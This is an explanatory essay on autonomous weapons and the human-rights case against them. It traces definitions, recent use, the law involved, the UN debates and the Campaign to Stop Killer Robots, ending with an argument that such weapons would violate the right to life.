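# Human-rights arguments in the campaign against autonomous weapons, and what became of the larger fears

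## What is an autonomous weapon, and what does it mean to oppose one on human-rights grounds?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A person decides to switch it on, and usually decides where and for how long it will operate, but sensors and software determine who or what it hits. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy organisation, called for a ban on such weapons in 2012, and a coalition called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched within months. Several UN human-rights experts have since taken up the cause. Much of their case draws on the right to life and on human dignity, which people more often invoke about police shootings or the death penalty than about arms control. The same critics have also warned of mass killing, arms races and machines escaping human control, and those warnings have had a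 more mixed reception at the UN.

### What counts as autonomous

Christof Heyns's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) used the definition above almost word for word, and noted that the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch both accepted it. Heyns, a South African law professor, was a special rapporteur, one of the unpaid independent experts whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints to report on a single subject. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that acts as guardian of the law of war, applies the same test and explains in more detail how such weapons work. Sensors measure heat, movement, shape, speed or a radar signal in the surroundings. Software compares the readings with a "target profile", a generalised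 description such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. When the two match, the weapon fires. The ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* says: "It is the vehicle or the victim that triggers the strike, not the user." The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will strike, or when.

None of this requires artificial intelligence. A landmine fits the description, since anyone's footstep sets it off, and the ICRC calls mines rudimentary autonomous weapons. Heyns distinguished "autonomous" from "automatic", a word he reserved for machines such as household appliances that work in a structured and predictable setting. A mine doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it reacts as simply as an appliance but lies in open ground where a soldier or a farmer may step on it. States have left the question open. The *Rolling text* of the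 GGE on LAWS (2025), a draft on lethal autonomous weapon systems that a group of government experts has been working on in Geneva, gives a provisional characterisation that allows for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems". A separate 1997 treaty already bans anti-personnel mines, so the campaign is concerned with newer machines.

A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because a person picks each target. Heyns called this having a human "in the loop". Many drones can now lock on to a target the operator has chosen and steer the last stretch themselves, but the ICRC does not count this as the relevant kind of autonomy. An autonomous weapon can use the same airframe, however, and the ICRC reports that militaries want to add the autonomous use of force to armed drones that operators now fly by remote control.

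Missile-defence systems, such as the guns that warships use against incoming missiles, choose targets and fire without human intervention in some modes, and in those modes they count as autonomous weapons. They have drawn less protest than other autonomous weapons because they shoot at projectiles and a supervisor can usually switch them off. Heyns called this arrangement a human "on the loop", and he doubted its value in general. Robots often decide in nanoseconds, using information that the supervisor may have no practical way to inspect, and he considered people effectively out of the loop in those circumstances.

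Software that only recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon, because an officer still gives the order. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI treats it as a separate danger, partly because people rely too heavily on its output. An officer who approves each recommendation after glancing at it for a few seconds may exercise no more judgement than the supervisor Heyns worried about. The campaign's standard, "meaningful human control", depends on how far people really direct each use of force, so the officer's approval is little evidence that the standard has been met.

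### How far such weapons are in use

The ICRC's position paper of March 2026 says autonomous weapons are already used in current conflicts, though mostly within narrow limits. Armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the main exception. The paper also says those limits are under pressure from swarming, the spread of AI into targeting, and offensive types such as loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to hit.

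On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone struck a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the exiled Russian news outlet's summary of an investigation in *The New York Times*, explains why investigators believe no human chose the final target. The roughly six drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and they transmitted no radio signals. They carried small Nvidia computers costing a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials read the terrain images stored in the drone that hit the station, along with code that indicated what kinds of object it had learned to recognise. They say an operator sent the drone towards the station, where it picked out something like a propane tank by itself. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports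 that experts believe these are the first people Russia has killed without a human in the loop.

The evidence comes from one side in the war. The reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed. If the account is right, the case fits the Geneva characterisation, under which a system still counts as autonomous when a human has set the parameters of its targets. Such a case is still unusual. NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), published that November, described the AI-assisted weapons in use in Ukraine and Gaza as still under remote human control, and Meduza reports that until now machine vision has worked at scale only in the lock-on stage. Ukraine is also testing weapons in Crimea that select their own targets, with no reported deaths as of August.

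### Two bodies of law

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, accepts killing in war and regulates it. The rule of distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and precautions require attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians. These duties fall on people, but a commander who launches an autonomous weapon does not choose the particular strike. The ICRC therefore holds that the commander must judge beforehand whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, over the whole area and for as long as it is active.

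International human rights law governs what a state owes to each individual, in peace and in war. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone against arbitrary deprivation of life. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that oversees the treaty, calls this the supreme right in its interpretation of the article, *General comment No. 36*, and says states may not suspend it even in armed conflict. A violation also creates duties towards those left behind. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch emphasises the right to a remedy, which obliges states to prosecute gross violations. It also argues that developing and training autonomous weapons would probably require mass surveillance and so breach the right to privacy.

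The two bodies of law raise different questions about the Zaporizhzhia attack. A lawyer applying IHL would ask whether the petrol station was a military objective, what civilian harm the attackers should have expected, and what they did to reduce it. A lawyer applying human rights law would start with the student and the two men, and ask whether the state killed them arbitrarily and whether their families can get an investigation and a prosecution.

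The contrast is less sharp in war. The International Court of Justice advised in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that IHL determines whether a killing during hostilities is arbitrary. On that reading, an attack that satisfies IHL will normally satisfy the right to life as well, and human rights law mainly adds duties to investigate and to give redress. When police or border guards use force away from the battlefield, only human rights law applies, and it is much stricter about when the state may kill.

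Opposing an autonomous weapon on human-rights grounds therefore means making a claim on behalf of the person it kills. This is hardest for an enemy soldier, because IHL lets the other side kill him, even with a machine, if the attack follows its rules. Some campaigners hold that such an attack still wrongs him because no human being weighed his life. That claim requires either a broad reading of the right to life or an appeal to dignity that goes beyond settled law. The ICRC's position paper, a strict IHL analysis, leaves human rights law, policing, accountability, ethics and the risks of proliferation outside its scope.

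It also puts aside the Martens clause, the one provision of IHL that seems to invite moral argument. The clause, named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899, provides that where treaties are silent, custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect civilians and combatants. It appears in the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, and the Geneva experts have copied it into their draft. Human Rights Watch treats it as a moral standard for judging these weapons and argues that a machine without compassion could not easily meet the principles of humanity. L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, an account of a meeting on the ICRC's view, connects the clause with the loss of human agency, dignity and moral responsibility. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can outlaw a weapon by itself or only guides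 the interpretation of other rules. Either way, campaigners can use it to raise matters of conscience in a forum that deals only with the law of war.

### Three places to argue

The Human Rights Council in Geneva consists of 47 states elected by the General Assembly. It can decide by majority vote, but its resolutions are not binding. Other states and accredited campaign groups may speak in its debates. Its special rapporteurs write in their own names and need no government's approval for their conclusions, which allowed one of them, Heyns, to recommend in 2013 that states suspend work on some aspects of these weapons. Because the Council's mandate covers human rights everywhere, it can take up policing as readily as war.

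The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), also in Geneva, is a treaty for restricting particular weapons. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, counts 128 states parties. They held informal meetings of experts on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has met since 2017 and whose chair maintains the rolling text. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists the participants as states parties, other states, international organisations and non-governmental organisations, so campaigners may speak at the meetings. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that the chair held a separate online session for such observers in January 2026. Only the states parties decide, however, and they do so by consensus,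 so one objection can stop a text. States used the same procedure to ban blinding lasers in 1995. In November 2026, as Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Russia refused the word "negotiate" and states settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Each of the 193 UN members has one vote in the General Assembly in New York. Disarmament goes first to the Assembly's First Committee, which sets aside time for campaign groups to speak. No state has a veto, so a large majority can adopt a resolution over the objections of the main military powers, but the resolution is a recommendation and does not bind them. The Assembly can also connect the other two forums, as it did in resolution 80/57 of 2025, which praised the GGE's rolling text and took note of a 2022 Human Rights Council resolution.

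### Delegation and scale

People in these forums raise two different concerns. One, the delegation concern, is the objection to letting a machine decide that a person dies, whatever the result. Heyns wrote in his summary that "robots should not have the power of life and death over human beings." This objection applies to each death, and the number of deaths doesn't change its nature.

The large-scale dangers concern consequences, including mass killing, arms races and escalation, the spread of the weapons to armed groups or repressive governments, and machines acting outside human control. NPR relays a hypothetical example of mass killing, in which someone programs a swarm to kill everyone wearing a red sweater or everyone who speaks a certain language. Heyns foresaw an arms race if only some actors had the technology, and warned that autonomous systems might become unpredictable when they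 meet one another in battle. The ICRC's explainer adds that the weapons' speed may escalate a conflict before anyone can intervene.

The worries call for different remedies. Requiring a human to approve each attack would address the concern about delegation and slow a swarm down, but it would not stop two rivals from building swarms or a government from selling them. Caps on numbers and controls on transfers would help with those problems but would not help an individual soldier whom a machine has selected as a target. A text can therefore address one worry without addressing the other.

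A third complaint, mixed in with the other two, is that the machines make mistakes. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, told NPR that with present technology they cannot read the signals people use to recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering. This is probably the most persuasive argument at a diplomatic conference today, but it depends on what the machines can currently do.

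### The accurate machine

Some objections to autonomous weapons depend on engineering, and would no longer apply to a weapon that obeyed the law of war better than soldiers do. Such a weapon would never mistake a farmer for a fighter, would hold its fire when someone surrendered, and would not panic or take revenge. Heyns cited the roboticist Ronald Arkin and the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman for the view that this technology, within proper bounds, might make war more humane, in which case rejecting it outright could amount to a failure to protect life. He also cited critics who would refuse robots the power to decide who lives and dies "even if they could" comply with the law. The dispute continues, and El País's *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026), a Spanish version of the *Times* investigation, reports both the Red Cross's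 opposition and the view of some experts that these weapons are safer.

In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, an advocacy paper of June 2026, the ICRC replies that today's most technologically sophisticated wars have brought civilians widespread devastation, despite the promises of those promoting new weapons. This is a good reason to distrust such promises, but it does not answer the hypothetical test, which stipulates good results. A deeper reply is that lawfulness in war is a human judgement that nobody can hand over, so a machine can at most reproduce what a lawful commander would have done. The test is compatible with this view, because it leaves open whether good results amount to obeying the law.

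Making the machine accurate would resolve Haines's complaint but not the concern about delegation. Most of the large-scale dangers would also remain, because the skill that lets the machine tell a fighter from a farmer would work just as well for picking out the speakers of a particular language. The machine we are imagining would not massacre those people, but someone less scrupulous could rewrite its instructions so that it did.

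Three questions follow for any resolution, report or draft treaty on the subject. Does it name the concern, whether about delegation or about the larger dangers? Would the reason it gives still hold if the weapon were accurate? Does it require states to do or refrain from something, or does it only express worry?

Two ICRC documents recommend the same ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but their reasons differ, so what it means to oppose these weapons on human-rights grounds is a separate question. The position paper of March 2026 warns of escalation and the loss of human judgement over life and death, and calls for a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly. Its case against those that target people is that a person's status can change quickly before a strike, and a generalised profile copes badly with such changes. The explainer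 on the ICRC's website also argues that leaving life-and-death decisions to sensors and software is dehumanising in itself. If engineers one day built a weapon that could reliably recognise surrender, the position paper's argument for this ban would lose most of its force, but the explainer's objection to dehumanisation would still apply.

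## How did autonomous weapons get onto the UN agenda?

For about five years before the human-rights campaign began, the fear of machines that choose whom to kill was confined to a handful of academics, who talked mostly about arms races and international stability. The large advocacy organisations left the subject alone until Human Rights Watch called for a ban in November 2012. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in April 2013, states debated the subject at the Human Rights Council that May, and in November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold talks on it.

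### Warnings of a robot arms race

In August 2007 Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, wrote in *The Guardian* that the world was "sleepwalking into a brave new world" in which robots would decide whom to kill. The Kurzweil Library's *Robot wars are a reality* (2007) reprints the main passages. Sharkey thought the machines were far too stupid to make such decisions, feared that falling prices would set off an arms race, and called for international legislation. Six months later he warned the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, that terrorists might soon replace suicide bombers with robots.

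Scientific American reported that he initially proposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons until they could obey the rules protecting non-combatants. At the time, computers could not reliably pick out a cow in a barnyard. But an accurate machine would meet his condition, so the ban would end just when the weapons became good enough to buy in quantity.

In September 2009 Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, not to be confused with the Red Cross committee, the ICRC). The four had been reading one another's papers (Altmann, Asaro and colleagues, 2013, *Armed military robots*) and shared a worry about what armed unmanned vehicles would do to peace. In ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) they called for talks on an arms-control regime. The talks would consider how the machines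 might make war easier to start; bans on armed autonomous systems, nuclear weapons on any unmanned vehicle, and robot weapons in space; and limits on the range and weapons of remotely operated systems. The concern about delegating killing to machines takes up half a line: "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people".

A year later ICRAC held a larger workshop in Berlin on 20–22 September, according to the funder's project page, Deutsche Stiftung Friedensforschung's *Arms Control for Robots* (2010). A majority voted for a longer text, the Berlin statement, and 21 participants signed it. They argued that armed robots would speed up war, undermine existing arms-control agreements and destabilise regions. Besides the bans ICRAC had already suggested, they proposed limits on the number, range, endurance and payload of each state's remotely operated armed vehicles. The statement's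 closing passage describes the "nightmare" of people losing control over security and the conduct of war to an armed technology.

The signatories also wrote that it was unacceptable for a machine to decide on the use of force, and that at least one person must answer for every such decision. A note to the text applies this principle to decisions ranging from killing or injuring one person to starting a fight between military units or starting a war. The signatories accepted that this principle might make robots less effective in combat, especially against other robots, and welcomed this as a form of arms control.

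Neither text mentions human rights. In 2013, the same four founders wrote that states had failed to discuss the "ethical, humanitarian and human rights issues", so by then they had adopted their new allies' vocabulary.

### A rights expert takes an interest

Philip Alston, an Australian law professor, came to autonomous weapons through his work on drones. As special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, he published a study in June 2010 of targeted killings by the United States, Israel and Russia. Later that year, he covered those killings again in a report to the United Nations General Assembly and added a chapter on robots. At the time, a person chose the target for nearly all armed robots, but he cited exceptions under development. South Korea was testing a sentry gun in the demilitarised zone that could reportedly fire by itself, though commanders still decided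 whether it fired. Israel had remote-controlled machine guns along the Gaza border and, according to press reports he cited, planned a version that would need no human at any stage.

Alston's premise was that these machines mattered for the right to life and for the fight against unlawful killing. Much of the chapter concerns responsibility. He asked whether the programmer, the commander, the manufacturer, or a soldier who could have intervened but didn't would be responsible if a robot killed civilians. Some unmanned systems kept no record of their actions for investigators to examine. He doubted that anyone could supervise the machines properly, and cited research in which operators' performance fell by half when they controlled just two unmanned aircraft at once. He also worried that insurgents might hack the weapons and that governments would go to war more readily if their own soldiers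 stayed at home.

Alston therefore shared some of ICRAC's fears, including that robots make war easier to start. His chapter does not discuss an arms race or the stability of relations between rival powers. It mentions nuclear weapons in one sentence, about military planners who thought unmanned aircraft might be able to carry them before anyone had developed the safeguards. The arms controllers had declared it unacceptable for machines to decide to kill, whereas Alston only listed the issue as a question for a group of experts that he wanted the Secretary-General to convene. He proposed that the group consider three standards, all of which an autonomous weapon could meet: safety at least equal to that of manned weapons, testing before deployment, and recording equipment to help investigators.

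Alston also tried to explain why human-rights organisations had ignored the topic. The information was in military laboratories and specialist journals, few human-rights lawyers understood the engineering, and rich countries would build the robots while poorer ones suffered most of the harm. Floods in Pakistan and killings in Congo looked more urgent. Anything that resembled science fiction, he wrote, seemed to belong "in an Asimov novel or Terminator film". Christof Heyns, who had just succeeded him as rapporteur, presented the report to the Assembly's human rights committee, according to the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune. Although this UN document had put the issue to every government in the world in the language of the right to life, states did not debate it for another two and a half years.

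### Why the advocacy organisations waited

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, was already studying this kind of silence. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, Carpenter (2011) asked why campaigners had won bans on some weapons while equivalent ones went uncondemned. She argued that much of the answer lay with the few best-connected organisations in an advocacy network, because the others look to them before taking up a cause. In *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda*, Carpenter, Duygulu and colleagues (2014) then put the question to practitioners in focus groups. The participants mentioned the person promoting an issue, the organisation that might adopt it and the political climate, but when they judged particular issues, they talked mostly about the nature of the issue and relations within the network.

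Human Rights Watch and the ICRC, the two organisations Carpenter considers most powerful in this field, at first turned down the issue of autonomous weapons as too much like science fiction. Carpenter writes in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy* that ICRAC's appeals received almost no attention until Human Rights Watch published its report in 2012. Within a month nine well-known organisations had joined a steering committee, and by the middle of May 2013 the campaign had 29 members. The argument against the weapons had hardly changed in the meantime, so on her account the standing of the organisation making it mattered more than how the argument was worded.

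Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), in *'Targeting Lethal Weapons'*, accept that a network was at work but doubt that two gatekeepers ran it. They point out that the cause looked unpromising by the usual standards. It had no victims to photograph and no government to sponsor it as Canada had sponsored the landmine campaign, and two other weapons campaigns were already competing for the same donors. They argue that the campaign arose because a small group of professionals, who had worked together against landmines and then cluster bombs, needed a new project and wanted to be first to define it. The cluster-munitions treaty came into force in August 2010. When the new campaign launched, seven of the eight organisations on its steering committee had taken part in the landmine campaign or had leaders who did.

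The two accounts differ over who moved first. Carpenter emphasizes a September 2011 speech by the ICRC's president, Jakob Kellenberger, as the moment the issue became respectable. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen reply that Kellenberger discussed cyberwarfare and drones before autonomous systems, and asked his audience to consider how such weapons might spare civilians. They instead stress 5 March 2012, when Article 36, a small British group founded by two veterans of the cluster-bomb campaign, became the first NGO to call publicly for a ban. Human Rights Watch, which had circulated a planning memo for months without urgency, began work soon afterwards.

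Competition may explain the pace, but not why Human Rights Watch started. According to Altmann and colleagues, it had already approached ICRAC in February, a month before Article 36 went public, to ask how autonomous weapons related to the law of war. The memo dates from October 2011, a few weeks after Kellenberger's speech, and the ICRC had first raised concerns in a report that year. The timing fits Carpenter's view that respectable organisations embolden one another, but the memo is weak evidence of a turning point because nobody hurried to act on it.

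The organisations leading the campaign also affected its demands. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated it, told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, "We don't do arms control." She called their work humanitarian disarmament, meaning bans on weapons because of what they do to people. The campaign accordingly demanded a treaty against developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen describe ICRAC as favouring regulation where Human Rights Watch wanted prohibition, but ICRAC had proposed a ban on armed autonomous systems in 2009. The campaign kept that proposal and dropped those aimed at the military balance, which were caps on remotely operated vehicles and bans on nuclear-armed robots and robots in space.

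It did so out of professional habit, and human-rights law had little to do with it. The fear of an arms race survived as an argument. When the campaign launched, Human Rights Watch warned that if one country deployed the weapons, others might feel compelled to follow, "leading to a robotic arms race". Only the proposed limits on armed robots that were not fully autonomous disappeared.

### The report, the directive and the name

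On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a fifty-page report arguing that fully autonomous weapons could not comply with the law of war and that nobody could be held to account for what they did. In its announcement Human Rights Watch added that robots would feel no compassion, that autocrats could turn them on their own people, and that governments would find it easier to go to war. The announcement does not invoke the right to life or human dignity. Although both are human rights organisations, they opened the campaign with a case drawn mainly from the law of war, and Alston and Heyns brought in the right to life.

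Two days later the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its first policy on autonomy in weapons. For up to ten years, the directive generally allowed only non-lethal systems to be fully autonomous unless senior officials waived the rule, so Human Rights Watch welcomed it as, in effect, the world's first moratorium. The American delegate in Geneva later described it instead as a "flexible" framework for developing and using such weapons, with a strict review for certain new types. Altmann and colleagues thought that after the report and the directive "the international debate shifted into a new gear".

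The directive was only part of the reason autonomous weapons reached the UN agenda. It showed diplomats that the leading military power considered the problem real enough to regulate, which no advocacy report could have done, and it gave Heyns a precedent when he asked other states for national moratoria. But the organisations that formed the coalition had already agreed to do so at a meeting in New York, in October by ICRAC's account and on 17 November according to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen. Heyns had also begun his research by then. *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems* (2014), an article from his own university institute, the Institute for International and Comparative Law in Africa, describes how he consulted roboticists, soldiers and philosophers in Pretoria in 2012, before further meetings in New York and Florence.

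The campaign launched in London on 23 April 2013, when a friendly-looking robot crossed Parliament Square handing out stickers. Sceptics have suspected that the campaign won much of its support because the phrase "killer robots" frightened people. Wareham credits the phrase to Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for the landmine campaign, although a headline about Sharkey's 2008 lecture had already used "killer military robots". Carpenter's survey found that support for a ban campaign was the same whether the question used the campaign's name or a drier description of fully autonomous weapons. She did think the name affected press coverage. The phrase's associations with film had also made respectable organisations shy away from adopting the issue for years, so it probably hurt the issue before it helped the campaign with journalists. No government used the phrase in the transcripts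 of the UN debate that followed.

### The Human Rights Council, 30 May 2013

Heyns's report appeared on the Council's website on 26 April, three days after the launch. *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (Wareham, 2013) describes how the campaign prepared for the debate. Its members had advised Heyns while he was writing. Human Rights Watch briefed diplomats from 13 countries before the report was public, campaigners in 14 countries wrote to their foreign ministers, and two days before the debate 26 states sent people to a campaign event at the UN. Veterans of earlier weapons campaigns knew how to do this kind of outreach, which nobody had done for Alston.

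When he presented the report on 30 May, Heyns asked for a "collective pause" and called war without reflection "mechanical slaughter". *UN Special Rapporteur Calls for Moratorium on Lethal Autonomous Robots* (Wittes, 2013) reproduces his remarks in full. Heyns wanted the Council to urge every state to adopt a moratorium on producing, acquiring and using the weapons until an international framework was in place. He also asked the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene a high-level panel to propose that framework. Governments then had up to three minutes each to speak, in their first discussion of autonomous weapons in any international forum.

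Wareham counts two dozen states, a figure that seems to include regional groups and the UN's own disarmament office. Her transcripts, taken from the UN webcast, contain statements by 19 governments speaking for themselves:

- Algeria, Cuba, Egypt, Morocco and Sierra Leone from Africa and the Caribbean, with Brazil and Mexico from Latin America
- China, Indonesia, Iran and Pakistan from Asia
- Austria, France, Germany, Russia, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States

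The European Union, the Latin American and Caribbean group and the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation also spoke. All five permanent members of the Security Council took part. Fifteen more states contributed to the session without mentioning robots.

Pakistan went furthest, saying that national moratoria were not enough and that states should consider a ban, as they had with blinding lasers. Speaking for the 56 Islamic states, its delegate asked Heyns whether an international process towards a ban was needed. Cuba and Sierra Leone endorsed the moratorium, and Algeria asked what could be done beyond it. Brazil, Switzerland and Sierra Leone supported the expert panel. Morocco suggested a code of conduct. Germany preferred transparency and proposed that states report unmanned systems to the UN's register of conventional arms. China asked for more study, and Russia for openness and respect for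 both bodies of law at every stage of development.

Only Britain declared its opposition to a ban, arguing that existing law was sufficient. Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* attributes the same view of the law to the European Union, but in the transcript the EU's delegate said only that international humanitarian law governs such weapons, not that it was sufficient.

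The right to life came up throughout the debate, and Mexico called it the fundamental right that states should defend, but delegates also raised other concerns. The Latin American and Caribbean group feared an arms race, as well as reprisals and terrorism in response to robot attacks. Egypt mentioned terrorists and organised crime, and Brazil mentioned armed groups and the "trivialization of war". Pakistan argued that robots would make war more frequent and that a side whose soldiers faced no danger was engaged in one-sided killing. Cuba foresaw a perpetual battlefield that could reach anywhere. Russia's delegate warned that the machines could undermine the international legal order.

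When states first discussed autonomous weapons at the Human Rights Council, most of the large-scale dangers came up. The main ones on ICRAC's list that did not were nuclear weapons and the instability that comes from machines reacting to one another. The discussion was broad partly because Heyns's report covered far more than the right to life, and partly because several delegations really wanted to talk about American drones. Iran and Cuba treated drones and autonomous weapons as almost one problem, while Britain took care to separate them.

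Most of the objections to holding the discussion in the Council came from Western governments. Britain said the Council should not deal with the matter at all. The United States said it went beyond the Council's "core expertise" and asked for a forum focused on IHL that included military experts and states building or considering such systems. The European Union wanted to move the debate to the UN's arms-control bodies. Austria liked the idea of an expert panel but thought the Council was the wrong body to set it up. France named the CCW as the right place and questioned the need for a panel under the High Commissioner for Human Rights. Brazil also proposed the CCW for any future rules but said the Council should still assess the weapons from its own perspective. The governments asking for a moratorium or a ban did not object to the Council holding the discussion.

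The rights language explains why the issue came up in this venue better than it explains why it drew so much interest. Heyns had used the same office and the same concepts to report on police shootings at demonstrations, the death penalty, the protection of journalists and armed drones. He said in the Institute for International and Comparative Law in Africa article that none of those reports drew a comparable response. He thought the one on autonomous weapons had "hit a raw nerve" because most people find the idea of machines deciding who lives frightening. That fear is the everyday form of the concern about delegating such decisions to machines, and Sharkey had appealed to it in 2007 without mentioning rights.

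The campaign could not have supplied Heyns's position as rapporteur, which let him bring the subject to the Council without a government sponsor. At the CCW, a government has to propose a topic and the others have to agree, and the campaign had no government willing to sponsor it. Once Heyns had raised the subject at the Council, 19 governments had to work out what they thought. The campaigners had contacts and might eventually have found a sponsor at the CCW themselves, but it would very likely have taken longer.

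### The move to the weapons convention

The Council could not act quickly, because Sweden, which by custom drafts its resolution on unlawful killings, said the next one would come in 2014. In the meantime, the British House of Commons debated the subject within a month of the meeting, the European Parliament addressed it in a resolution, and speakers raised it at the General Assembly's First Committee in October. The UN's disarmament office had already told the Council that states need not wait for a weapon to exist before restricting it, and cited as proof the ban on blinding lasers, which is a protocol to the CCW. Pakistan, the keenest state, had used the same example to argue for prohibition, so both it and the more reluctant states had reasons to consider the CCW.

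In November 2013 the parties to the CCW agreed to hold four days of informal talks the following May on "lethal autonomous weapons systems". They committed only to discussion. Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, the French disarmament ambassador, chaired both the November meeting and the talks.

France contributed a good deal to this outcome. Its delegate had argued in May that the CCW would bring together the legal, technical and military expertise needed for a "calm" discussion and would include everyone whose agreement a rule needed. She had also said that France neither had nor wanted weapons capable of firing independently, which made it a credible broker. French diplomacy explains where the subject went after May, but has little bearing on how it reached the UN. France also met little resistance, since the United States, Britain and the European Union had all asked for such a forum, and the campaign,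 whose members had won the laser ban at the CCW, welcomed any forum that would start work.

Moving the issue to the CCW weakened the position of those who had spoken most strongly in May. Few governments had backed a moratorium or a ban, but at the Council they could have tried to build a majority. In the CCW, any one government could block a text, and Britain was content with existing law. The new mandate also described the topic as a type of weapon and left out the right to life, although Alston and Heyns had introduced the subject as a right-to-life issue.

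Delegates from 87 countries came to the talks in May 2014, according to Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014). Heyns, one of the invited experts, later admitted he had worried on the first day that the military specialists would dismiss the problem as imaginary, but they did not. He had welcomed the CCW's decision as an important step, but he did not want it to be the only one. In his next report to the Council, excerpted in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report of the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2014), he warned that a lasting solution would be less likely if either disarmament bodies or human-rights bodies dealt with the weapons alone. He asked the Council to keep them on its agenda, in particular for the rights to life and dignity. Experience with drones suggested to him that states would use autonomous weapons outside recognised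 wars. By June 2014 he also thought he had underestimated how soon police forces would have them, and a treaty on the weapons of war was not an obvious place to deal with police use.

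## Would autonomous weapons violate the right to life?

Human Rights Watch widened its legal case in 2014 with police robots in mind. *Losing Humanity*, its earlier report with the Harvard clinic, had relied almost entirely on the law of war and the difficulty of holding anyone to account. It argued that a machine could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians or weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, and that using one would conflict with the Martens clause. Most of this had little bearing on a robot that police might send to a demonstration, where the law of war does not apply.

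Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, written by Bonnie Docherty and published by the same two organisations in May 2014, extended the case to peacetime. Docherty argued that the weapons threatened the right to life and the right to a remedy, and undermined the principle of human dignity. She expected police to use them against crime and riots, and governments to use them against opponents or in counter-terrorism operations that fall short of war.

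### The argument, premise by premise

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids states to take life "arbitrarily" and leaves the word undefined. Its drafters considered listing the permissible killings and decided against it. Docherty filled in the meaning from two sets of UN standards for police, a code of conduct from 1979 and the Basic Principles on force and firearms from 1990. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

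1. A state must not kill anyone arbitrarily. Outside combat, a killing by its agents is arbitrary unless the force was necessary, came as a last resort and was proportionate to the threat.
2. Necessity: officers may shoot to kill only when they cannot otherwise protect life, and whether that is so depends largely on what the person in front of them intends.
3. Last resort: officers must first try milder means, such as persuasion or physical restraint, or have good reason to think they would fail.
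4. Proportionality: officers must use no more force than the threat requires, which means weighing such things as the person's state of mind and demands.
5. Human judgement: each condition calls for a judgement about one individual's conduct, in circumstances that no programmer can fully foresee. People make such judgements partly by recognising themselves in the other person.
6. An autonomous weapon cannot judge in this way, and no human being does so for it at the moment it fires.
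7. Such a weapon would therefore be prone to kill arbitrarily.

Suppose a neighbour calls the police about a man shouting on the landing of a block of flats with a kitchen knife in his hand, and the police send an armed robot that chooses its own targets. The robot can detect the knife as well as an officer could, but whether the man is about to hurt anyone depends on subtler signs, such as his tone of voice. He may have locked himself out and been trying to force his own door, which an officer who had once lost a key might guess. He may also step towards the robot because he doesn't know whether it can hear him. If the robot classifies the step as an attack and fires, it kills a man who threatened nobody, and the killing fails the test of necessity.

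The officer could also ask him to put the knife down, offer to call a locksmith, or wait. Docherty doubted that a robot could calm someone or take him prisoner, so it might shoot when milder means were still available. If the man lunged at the neighbour, the officer would still have to use the least force that would stop him, and she might see that he was drunk and slow enough to push aside.

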